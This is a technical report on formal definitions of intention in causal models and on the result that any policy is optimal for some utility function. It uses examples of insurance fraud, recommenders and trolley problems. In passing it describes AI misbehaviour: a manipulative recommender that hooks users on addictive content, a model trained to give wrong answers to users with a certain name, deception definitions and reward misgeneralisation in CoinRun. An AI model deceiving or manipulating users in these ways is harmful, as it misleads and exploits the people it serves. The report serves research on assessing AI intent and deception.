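# Formal definitions of intent and the fact that every policy maximizes some utility function

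## Policies, utility functions and causal models of a decision

A formal definition of intention is a mathematical rule that separates the effects an agent acted to bring about from the side effects of its action. This report concerns two such definitions, one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and one that builds on it, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Both use a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that are better for the agent, to identify which outcomes gave the agent reason to act as it did. Someone has to supply the utility function before either definition can be applied.

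In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Most people would say that Bob intended to get the money and that the loss of the car was a side effect. (Lawyers also recognize indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intended. The definitions here concern direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the outcome.) This judgment follows if Bob's utility function counts money and ignores cars. But someone could instead describe Bob with a utility function that values the destruction of Alice's car and gives the money no weight. Burning the garage would still be Bob's best option, but destroying the car would now be his intention and the money a side effect, even though he did nothing differently. If whoever assesses Bob may choose his utility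 function, they seem able to choose his intention too.

When we judge a person's intent, we can use other evidence. Bob may have filed a claim the next morning, or may have been feuding with Alice for years. There is often less evidence of this kind for a computer program, so the conclusion depends more on the choice of utility function.

### Policies and what makes them optimal

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision for each possible observation. Bob observes nothing that matters, so he has just two policies, to burn and not to burn. A second example from Ward and colleagues allows more policies. A recommender system serves a user who prefers either comedy or drama, each with probability one half. The system observes the preference and then shows a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches only if the content matches the preference or is addictive.

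With two possible observations and three possible decisions, there are nine policies. Each can be written as a table with two rows, such as "comedy lover: show comedy; drama lover: show drama". A system that stores such a table and reads off the matching row is a lookup table, and it never computes the consequences of a decision. Another system might predict how the user will react to each option and pick the best one. The two systems can have exactly the same policy.

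Let the recommender's utility be 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy is the probability-weighted average of the utilities it may lead to. Showing comedy to everyone has expected utility ½, because only half the users will watch. Matching the user's preference and showing everyone addictive content both have expected utility 1.

A policy π is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility, that is, if EU(π) ≥ EU(π′) for every alternative π′. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in this sense, which allows ties. In the recommender example, four of the nine policies are optimal. Ward and colleagues name two of them, the helpful policy that matches preferences and the manipulative policy that always shows addictive content. The other two are hybrids that match the preferences of one kind of user and show addictive content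 to the other. None of the four is uniquely optimal, because that would require EU(π) > EU(π′) for every other policy π′.

The later arguments depend on the difference between optimal and uniquely optimal policies. Finding a utility function that makes a policy optimal may reveal nothing about the policy. If every outcome has the same value, all nine of the recommender's policies are optimal, including the one that shows comedies to people who want drama. A utility function that makes a policy uniquely optimal is more informative because it ranks that policy above every alternative, which gives a reason to choose it over the others.

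There are also two cases in which a policy cannot be uniquely optimal. Unless utility depends on the coin itself, a policy that tosses a coin between two decisions has an expected utility equal to the average of theirs. It can therefore be optimal only if the two decisions tie, and choosing either one outright is then just as good. Two policies that differ only in their response to an observation of probability zero also always tie. If no user preferred drama, for example, changing the drama row of the table would not change the policy's expected utility.

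### The garage as a causal model

Expected utility ranks Bob's options but does not separate what the fire causes from what Bob wants from it. Separating them requires a causal model. Everitt and colleagues use the structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), which consists of a graph and a set of equations. The graph's arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has three kinds of variable: chance variables, which describe the world; decision variables, which represent the agent's choice; and utility variables, whose values are numbers the agent wants to be high. Every variable except the decision has an equation that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from a random input of its own. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as its equation.

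Bob's case needs four variables. D is the decision, 1 if Bob burns the garage and 0 if he does not. I is 1 if the insurer pays. C is 1 if Alice's car is destroyed. U is Bob's utility. Arrows run from D to I, from D to C and from I to U, and the equations are

I = D

C = D

U = I

Bob's spiteful double, who cares only about the car, has the same first two equations, with U = C in place of the third.

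| Bob's policy | D | I | C | Utility if U = I | Utility if U = C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do not burn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree in both rows. Burning is uniquely optimal under either utility function, so requiring an action to be uniquely optimal, not just optimal, does not distinguish the greedy Bob from the spiteful one.

The two founding papers differ slightly in what utility can depend on. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework, a utility function assigns a number to each world, which is a complete list of the values of the model's variables, so utility may depend on anything in the model, including the action itself. In a SCIM, U depends only on the variables from which the modeller has drawn arrows to U. A SCIM may represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues call the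 second the standard reading when analysing intention, because what people intend depends on what they believe.

A **setting**, written e, is one assignment of values to all the random inputs of the model. In the garage example so far, the random inputs change nothing, so they can be left out. Suppose instead that the insurer pays nine claims in ten. The equation for the insurance becomes I = D × E, where the random input E is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so there are two settings, e = 1 and e = 0. The setting and Bob's policy together determine the value of every variable. For example, if Bob burns the garage when e = 0, the car is destroyed and the insurer pays nothing. With U = I, burning the garage now has an expected utility of 0.9. Settings matter for intention because an agent may bring about an outcome on purpose in some settings and get it by luck in others.

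**Interventions.** An intervention changes the model by fixing a variable at a value or replacing its equation. Fixing I at 1 means supposing that the insurer pays whatever Bob does. This replaces the equation I = D with I = 1 and removes the arrow from D to I. Since U = I, both of Bob's policies now yield 1, so burning is still optimal but Bob no longer has a reason to prefer it. Fixing C at 1 means supposing that the car is a wreck whatever Bob does, perhaps because a truck has already run over it. Burning then still yields 1 and not burning still yields 0. Both definitions of intention depend on comparisons like these.

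Suppose, for example, that the insurer stops covering fires and instead pays a bonus to owners whose garages are still standing. The equation for I is then replaced by I = 1 − D, and if Bob wants money, he should leave the garage alone.

An intervention supports different inferences from an observation. In the original model, someone who sees the wreck of Alice's car can infer that Bob lit the fire and that the insurer will pay, but someone who wrecks the car with a truck can infer neither. An intervention's effect can also depend on when the agent learns of it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that an agent knows of before it chooses a policy from interventions that come after the choice. Bob can drop his plan to burn the garage on Tuesday if he learns on Monday that the insurer will pay regardless, but not if he learns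 on Wednesday.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. In the garage model, D → I → U and D → C are directed paths. No directed path leads from C to U, so nothing that happens to the car can change Bob's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from the decision through that outcome to utility. The graph alone therefore rules out that Bob intended to destroy the car. But someone who prefers the spiteful reading can add an arrow from C to U, and the graph then no longer rules out that intent.

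A structural causal game extends the SCIM to several agents by giving each agent its own decision and utility variables. Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', replaces the single optimal policy.

### Intention and trained networks

Researchers want to define intention for AI systems largely because other concepts, most clearly deception, depend on it. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say that one agent deceives another about a proposition when the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the proposition, and the first does not believe it. Without the condition on intention, the definition could count an honest mistake that misled someone as deception.

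The condition is hard to check in practice. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a language model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user had a particular name. They argue that the model is probably just executing a trained response and not trying to make that user believe anything. In the terms above, the model's policy has a special row for one name. Calling the behaviour strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which Smith and colleagues think may, in the worst case, be underdetermined for current language models.

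Manipulation raises the same difficulty. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The intent axis separates a system that influences people by chance from one that does so systematically to reach some further result. This distinction is useful because the helpful and the manipulative recommender earn the same utility, but only the manipulative one does so by getting the user hooked.

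Intent also matters for moral responsibility. In the trolley problem, an agent can pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, in their technical sense, but did not intend it, and that judgments of moral responsibility need both facts. Their measure of praiseworthiness is zero for any good outcome that the agent did not intend. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, point out that when an autonomous system does harm, its developers may lack the mental state that legal liability requires and its users may be too far from the decision, while the system itself cannot bear legal duties. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features of behaviour, including foresight and persistence over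 time. The proposal is untested and needs no utility function, but it grades how purposeful a system is in general and would not settle which outcome the system intended in a particular case.

Some researchers prefer to define deception without intent. *AI Deception* (2025) calls a signal deceptive if it reliably induces a false belief, prompts the receiver to act on that belief, and brings the sender an actual or potential gain in utility. This functional definition avoids the need to infer an intention, but applying it still requires choosing a utility function to determine what counts as a gain for the sender.

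An economics textbook states an agent's utility function first and derives the policy from it, so it is clear which function to attribute to the agent. With a trained neural network, the policy comes first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, as a search through possible policies for one that collects the most reward. The reward function provides feedback to the network during training. Developers end up with a policy encoded in numerical weights, which contain no explicit statement of a utility function.

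The reward function cannot always stand in for the agent's utility function, because several candidates can remain after training. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, in which the player must collect a coin that by default lies at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had coincided during training, as I and C do in Bob's garage, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

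Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that some criteria in the formal definitions are hard to establish without access to the agent's utility function and its model of the world. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, may one day provide that access. Until then, the assessor has to supply a utility function, and checking that it fits the system's behaviour is a very weak test. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a proof that, in any Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent acting step by step in a changing environment), every policy is optimal for some reward function. So an assessor can always find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, even if the system is a lookup table.

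## The Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner and Ward definitions of intention

Both definitions build on the same test, which is whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if an outcome of its action had been certain to happen anyway. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow without her, she would not bother, so she waters them intending to make them grow. Watering also uses up the water in her can. If that water were certain to leak away whatever she did, she would still want to water the plants, so using it up is a side effect.

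Working out what the agent would have done requires a utility function. If the assessor may choose that function, the exact wording of the definitions determines how much intent they can read into the agent's behaviour.

### Intended actions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention relative to an epistemic state, written (Pr, K, u). K is a set of pairs (M, e), each consisting of a causal model M and a setting e of its random inputs. Pr is the probability that the agent gives to each pair before acting, and u assigns a utility to every world. The agent can therefore be unsure of the equations as well as of the random inputs. Bob, for example, may doubt whether his insurance covers fires at all. The expected utility of an action a is a sum over all the pairs in K:

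EU(a) = Σ Pr(M, e) × u(the world that a produces in (M, e))

An agent intended an action a if it performed a, had at least one other action available, and expected at least as much utility from a as from any alternative, so that EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available a′. This condition separates deliberate actions from accidents. Someone who has an epileptic seizure has no alternative and so does not intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson in the same way. A climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He had no other option, so he did not intend to let go, even if a calmer man in his place would have done it on purpose.

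### Intending to affect a variable

An agent who intends an action need not intend all its effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate the intended effects from the rest by comparing the action a with a reference set REF(a) of other actions. EU(a′; S from a) is the expected utility of doing a′ while the variables in the set S keep, in every setting, the values that a would have given them. Everything outside S follows from a′ in the usual way.

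The agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if there is a set S that contains O and meets two conditions:

(a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′; S from a)

(b) EU(a) > max EU(a′; T from a) for every strict subset T of S

Both maxima range over the actions a′ in REF(a). Condition (a) requires that some reference action be at least as good as a once the outcomes in S are guaranteed. Condition (b) requires S to be minimal, meaning that no reference action would be as good as a if the guarantee left out any members of S.

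In the garage with U = I, burning yields 1, and the only reference action is not to burn.

| Outcomes kept as burning would leave them | Bob's utility if he does not burn |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Car destroyed (C) | 0 |
| Insurance paid (I) | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The set {I} meets both conditions, so Bob intends to affect the insurance. The set {C} fails condition (a). The set {I, C} meets condition (a) but fails condition (b), because {I} alone is enough to meet condition (a). No minimal set contains C, so the effect on the car is a side effect.

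O can be part of a larger set because an agent may intend several outcomes when any one of them would be enough to motivate the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and that each death is worth 50 to him. If he gets away with it, planting the bomb yields 100. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, not planting it would yield only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same is true for Sibella. If we tested the deaths one at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. But if both deaths were guaranteed, not planting the bomb would also yield 100. The two deaths therefore form a minimal set, and Louis intends each of them.

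Minimality can also exclude something that the agent plainly wants. A student assigns a utility of 10 to good grades, 10 to a job and −1 to studying, and good grades lead to the job. Studying gives her a total of 19. If the job were guaranteed, not studying would give her only 10, so she would still study. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would give her 20, so she would not study. The grades therefore form a minimal set by themselves and no minimal set contains the job, which means that she intends to get the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit the example to Sander Beckers, solve the problem by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a second minimal set, so she also intends to get the job.

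They accept that intention depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops short of the five people only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, an agent who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death.

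### Choosing the reference set

The assessor has to choose REF(a) as well as the utility function. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which including every alternative to a in REF(a) leads to the wrong answer. Daniel, a philanthropist, cares equally about schools and clinics. He can choose program 1, which supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or program 2, which supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or he can do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either program costs 1. Program 1 has the highest net value, 8, so he chooses it. Intuitively, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

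| Outcomes kept as program 1 would leave them | Value of program 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the five schools makes program 2 worth 9, so Daniel would switch to it and gain the extra clinic. The schools are then a minimal set on their own, so he does not intend to support the clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, neither guarantee is enough by itself, because doing nothing is worth 8 only with both. Daniel therefore intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

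Changing the reference set can also remove an intention. Someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend intends both results if the alternative is not working. But if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this freedom might seem to lead to ad hoc choices. They suggest that the reference set contain the default action, which is often to do nothing, and sometimes also whatever society regards as the moral choice. Suppose an agent saves one person when he could have saved two others by sacrificing his new shoes. It follows that he intended to spare the shoes only if the reference set includes saving the two. This guidance is sensible, but people can still disagree about what the set should include, and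 a trained network may have no obvious default action.

### Intending a particular outcome

So far the definition identifies variables and not their values. A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but certainly did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a further definition. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if

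(a) the agent intends to affect O by doing a,

(b) the agent gives some positive probability to a resulting in O = o, and

(c) fixing O at o gives at least as much expected utility as fixing it at any other value that O might take as a result of a.

The surgeon intended to cure the patient, even though the patient was not cured, because survival was possible and better than death. Similarly, if the insurer pays nine out of ten claims, Bob intends to get the money even if his claim is not paid.

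Condition (c) works less well for gambles. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win exactly that amount, even though she would be happy with any prize over $10,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" would be a better word here, and that it may then make sense to count all the reasonably good outcomes as hoped for.

Ward and colleagues find two more serious faults, which they illustrate with the recommender. Suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system a lot of watch time, but that nothing the system shows can make them fall asleep. The illustrative numbers below compare the manipulative policy, which always shows addictive content, with a policy that shows comedies to drama lovers and dramas to comedy lovers.

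| User | Probability | Utility, manipulative policy | Utility, mismatching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comedy | 0.4 | 1 (watches) | 0 (leaves) |
| Likes drama | 0.4 | 1 (watches) | 0 (leaves) |
| Falls asleep | 0.2 | 3 (app keeps running) | 3 (app keeps running) |
| Expected utility | | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Let H record what the user does: leave, watch, or sleep while the app runs. With the mismatching policy as the reference, the system intends to affect H. The best value that H might take is sleep, so by condition (c) the system intends that the user fall asleep, which it cannot influence. It does not intend that the user watch, even though that is the only reason to prefer the manipulative policy. The problem arises because condition (a) concerns the variable as a whole, while condition (c) picks out a value by its utility alone, and neither requires the action to make any difference to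 whether H takes that value.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues repair this with what they call a contextual intervention, which guarantees an outcome in only some settings. For an agent with policy π and a variable Y, the intervention specifies a set of settings w(Y). In those settings, Y takes the value it would have under π, and in all others it follows its usual equation.

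Their Definition 6 then runs as follows. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e by following π if

(1) there is a set of variables S that contains O, with a set of settings w(Y) for each Y in S, and e belongs to w(Y) for every Y in O;

(2) there is a reference policy π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; S from π in W),

where W is the collection of all the sets w(Y); and

(3) the inequality in (2) fails for every smaller choice of S or of any w(Y).

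The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the reference policy if the outcomes in S were guaranteed in the chosen settings. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes account for the agent's preference for π over π′. Condition (3) applies the minimality requirement to settings as well as variables.

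For the sleeping user, let S be {H}. Guaranteeing that the comedy lovers and drama lovers watch raises the mismatching policy's expected utility from 0.6 to 1.4, which equals that of the manipulative policy. Leaving out either group lowers it to 1.0, so both are needed. Adding the sleepers would change nothing, because their apps run all night under either policy, so minimality excludes them. The system therefore intentionally causes users to watch in the two settings where they are awake, but does not intentionally cause anyone to sleep.

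The garage example also gives the expected results with U = I. Suppose the insurer pays nine claims in ten. If the payment were guaranteed in the setting e = 1, Bob's expected utility without the fire would be 0.9, the same as with it, so he intentionally causes the payment in that setting. In e = 0 the insurer pays nothing whatever Bob does, so minimality excludes that setting. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car does not help him in either setting, so he does not intentionally cause it.

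Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes under theirs. Their definition keeps the same minimality condition on variables, so it still implies that the student does not intend to get the job. They also offer a behavioural definition that needs no utility function and depends on how the system's policy changes when an outcome is guaranteed.

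### Why ties yield no intended outcome

Minimality has a consequence that matters a great deal once the assessor is free to choose the utility function. The empty set is a strict subset of every other set. Condition (b) in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore applies to it, and keeping nothing fixed means simply doing a′. For T = ∅ the condition becomes

EU(a) > max EU(a′), with a′ in REF(a).

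So an agent can intend to affect something by doing a only if a is strictly better than every action in the reference set. If a only ties with the best of them, the agent would accept that alternative without any outcome being guaranteed, so no outcome explains why it chose a.

The same reasoning applies to Definition 6. Condition (3) requires the inequality to fail when S is empty, so EU(π) > EU(π′). Since π′ is a single policy from the reference set, the agent's policy only has to be strictly better than that one, and it may tie with others or do worse than them.

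The recommender without sleeping users shows how much this matters. The helpful and manipulative policies both have expected utility 1. Suppose the system is manipulative and the reference set contains all eight other policies. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends to affect nothing, not even whether users watch, because the helpful policy does equally well. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, we can choose the mismatching policy as π′. Its expected utility is 0 and rises to 1 only if both kinds of user are guaranteed to watch, so the system intentionally causes both to watch. This seems the better answer, since a system that gets users hooked surely intends them to watch. But if the reference set contains only the helpful policy, neither definition yields any intended outcome.

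The definition of an intended action differs in requiring only EU(a) ≥ EU(a′). An agent that is indifferent between all its options therefore intends whatever action it takes, even though it doesn't intend any outcome by taking it.

Definition 6 does not require π to be optimal either. A recommender that shows comedies to everyone has expected utility ½, well below the best possible. It still does better than the mismatching policy, so under the definition it intentionally causes comedy lovers to watch. Both papers do make the background assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility.

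All this depends on applying minimality to every subset, including those that omit the outcome in question. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition so that minimality applies only to subsets that contain O. Under that version, Bob would intend to destroy the car. To test whether he intended to affect it, we could take S = {I, C}, whose only strict subset containing C is {C}. That subset is not enough to make Bob give up the fire, so {I, C} would count as minimal. Ties would also pass the test, since the empty set would never be checked. Ashton uses the definition to conclude, as intuition suggests, that a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance did not directly intend to kill the passengers, but this follows from the original wording, not the restated one.

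### Intended outcomes and their causes

The example of the sleeping user suggests a rule that agents intend only what they bring about. Ward and colleagues prove a version of this rule in Theorem 7 of their preprint, which states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

"Actual cause" is a technical term from Halpern's work on causality. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred had the decision been different, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed handles cases with a back-up cause. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his rock if she had not. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but it would not have broken if Billy's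 not throwing were also held fixed, so her throw is an actual cause.

The theorem follows from minimality over settings. Suppose O would have had the same value in setting e if the agent had followed the reference policy with the other outcomes in S guaranteed. Then guaranteeing O in e would add nothing, and we could remove e from w(O). Condition (3) forbids that, so O would have had a different value.

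Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues borrow an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, grows so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so hitting the pedestrian does nothing to the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle's death and caused it, but he did not intentionally cause it by running over the pedestrian.

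Ward and colleagues derive Corollary 8 from the theorem: if an outcome is the same in setting e under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it in e with any policy. This covers the sleeping user, but the corollary as stated is slightly too strong because it ignores back-up causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a well-known case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that shows the problem. Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Suppose that Jones is certain of this, that Smith's death adds 10 to his utility, and that having to shoot would subtract 1.

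Poisoning Smith yields 10 and not poisoning him yields 9. Smith dies in both cases, so Corollary 8 implies that Jones does not intend the death. Under Definition 6, though, he does intend it, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also hold. If only the death is guaranteed, Jones still shoots, and not poisoning Smith yields 9. If only the absence of a shooting is guaranteed, Smith lives, and not poisoning him yields 0. Not poisoning him yields 10 only if both are guaranteed, so the two form a minimal set. Theorem 7 still holds, because the poisoning is an actual cause of the death once we keep fixed the fact that Jones did not shoot. Corollary 8 holds whenever the outcome would stay the same even with other outcomes kept fixed. The garage and recommender examples have no back-up causes, so the corollary does not conflict with Definition 6 there.

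An outcome is difference-making if it would have been different under some reference policy. Except in cases with back-up causes, every intended outcome is difference-making. Some difference-making outcomes are not intended, such as the wreck of Alice's car when Bob cares only about money.

By Theorem 10, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through O to utility. This condition, which already ruled out the car, follows from minimality. If no path leads from the decision to O, changing the policy cannot change O. If no path leads from O to utility, guaranteeing O cannot change the agent's expected utility. In either case we could leave O out of S. Conversely, Ward and colleagues prove that for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent intentionally cause an outcome of O. Whether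 the agent does so in a particular case depends on the equations, including the one for utility.

### Legal requirements and other approaches

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent, drawn mainly from criminal law. Among other things, an agent must be able to foresee a result to intend it, but the result need not be likely. For example, an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Ashton also says that courts should judge foresight by the agent's own beliefs, that an agent who intends an end also intends the necessary means, and that intent should not depend on success.

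Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets several of these requirements and that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does not. They are right about means and ends in simple chains. Under their definition, a robot that wants only to deliver coffee intends each necessary step, such as getting the beans, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. Their definition compares less well on failed attempts. When the assassin misses, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition still implies that he intended to kill. Under Ward and colleagues' Definition 6, he intentionally causes the death only in the settings where he hits, so we have to refer to settings that did not occur to describe the failed attempt.

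Ashton's definition of direct intent mostly avoids utility functions. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that the action could cause it. It also requires an aim, which the agent has if it aimed at or desired the result, or if it estimated that some other action was less likely to cause it. The second condition is easy to check, but it would make Bob's destruction of the car directly intended, since leaving the garage alone was less likely to destroy it. To conclude that Bob directly intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, we still need to know what he wanted.

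Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to putting the agent's intention into the causal model. They argue that decision and utility variables treat the agent as just another mechanism, and that linking effects back to the action that produces them makes the graph cyclic. The second objection does not apply to Definition 6, which compares policies within a graph that has no cycles. They instead join a model of what happened to a copy in which the agent did not intervene, and make the agent's action depend on values in the copy. On their account, a person smokes for pleasure if she would not smoke if it gave her no pleasure, but would still smoke if it left no tar in her lungs. The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph.

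Ashton uses the exploding plane to raise a different difficulty, which affects both main definitions. To test whether the owner intended to collect the insurance, we have to evaluate a world in which the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. The answer depends on the utility we give that world, even though no action of the owner's could produce it. In the garage example, the answer depends entirely on such worlds. The utility functions U = I and U = C differ only where the insurer pays and the car survives, or where the car is destroyed and the insurer does not pay, and Bob can produce neither world as long as I = D and C = D.

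## Utility functions that make any policy optimal, and the intentions they yield

Both definitions assume that an agent maximizes expected utility. An assessor who wants to attribute a particular intention to Bob therefore has to find a utility function under which burning the garage is his best option. This is never difficult, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. Usually there are many such functions, and they can imply different intentions.

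### Why every policy is optimal for something

The proof is Proposition 3 in the appendix of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. For any given policy, the reward can be defined as 0 when the agent takes an action that the policy might take in that state, and −1 otherwise. The policy then always earns a total of 0. No policy can earn more, because no reward is positive, so the given policy is optimal.

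We can apply the construction to a small system from the same paper. The system has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent starts in either with equal probability. At each step the agent chooses its next state, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. If the agent's policy is always to switch states, the construction gives a reward of 0 for switching and −1 for staying.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
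|---|---|
| Always switch | 0 |
| Settle in state 0 | −1.5 |
| Settle in state 1 | −1.5 |
| Always stay put | −2 |

Switching is uniquely optimal here. The paper points out that this happens for every deterministic policy, since the policy allows only one action in each state and any other action reduces the reward. But policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches still tie in total reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts a policy as optimal only if it takes the best actions in every state, including those the agent never reaches. The claim of uniqueness is correct under that definition.

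We can choose a reward function that makes any given policy optimal, but we can't produce every ranking of the policies this way. In the two-state system, reward functions can produce only half of the possible strict rankings of the four policies. For example, no reward function ranks always switching and always staying put above both of the policies that settle in one state.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues had already given a similar argument in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), as a reason for optimism. They asked whether a reward function could rule out every kind of misbehaviour that worries safety researchers. Suppose that some histories of the agent's actions and observations are acceptable. If the agent receives a reward every few steps only when its history so far is acceptable, then any optimal policy will behave acceptably. They added that such a reward function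 might still be hard to learn or to train an agent on in practice. Their reward depends on the whole history, whereas the one in Proposition 3 depends only on the current state and action.

For a single decision, let the utility be 1 if the agent makes the decision that a given policy prescribes for what the agent has observed, and 0 otherwise. That policy's expected utility is 1, and any other policy's is 1 minus the probability that it makes a different decision. So the given policy is uniquely optimal, except for ties with policies that differ from it only after observations of probability zero.

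### Policies that toss coins

A policy that chooses at random can be optimal but not uniquely optimal. If the agent in the two-state system tosses a fair coin in state 0 to decide whether to stay, the construction gives both actions a reward of 0 in that state, so always staying or always leaving does just as well.

No other reward function would break these ties in favour of the coin. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only among the optimal actions in each state, with any probabilities. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relies on a similar fact about a human and an AI assistant who share a payoff. Considering only deterministic pairs of policies is enough to find the best payoff they can achieve together.

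Ward and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, but their framework can still represent a coin toss as a random input that only the agent observes. Burning on heads and not burning on tails is then a deterministic policy, and it is uniquely optimal if utility is 1 when the decision follows this rule and 0 otherwise.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often drop the assumption of optimality instead. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the agent takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often. The relative frequencies of the agent's actions then indicate how much better one action is than another. The two definitions of intention do not use this information, because they compare only expected utilities.

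### Constant utility

The simplest way to make Bob's policy optimal is to give every outcome the same value. Burning the garage and leaving it alone then have equal utility. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an intended action, Bob intends whichever of the two he does, but he intends no outcome under either definition. The same is true if Bob cares only about something he cannot affect, such as whether it rains that night.

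Constant utility is also very unusual. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, compares policies by how often they lead the agent to visit each state. A constant reward makes every such pattern of visits optimal, but Turner proves that a reward function drawn from any continuous probability distribution makes just one pattern optimal with probability 1.

A tie is also easy to break. If Bob values the insurance money at 0.001 and everything else at 0, burning is uniquely optimal. Guaranteeing the money would raise the value of not burning from 0 to 0.001, which is enough to make him indifferent. He therefore intends to get the money, just as he would if he valued it at a million, because the definitions don't depend on how strong a reason is.

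### Action-matching utility

Now suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he burns the garage and 0 if he does not, whatever happens to the money and the car. In the garage model, this is U = D. Burning is uniquely optimal, so the empty set no longer explains his choice. No guarantee about the money or the car explains it either, because leaving the garage alone would still yield 0, so Bob intends neither outcome.

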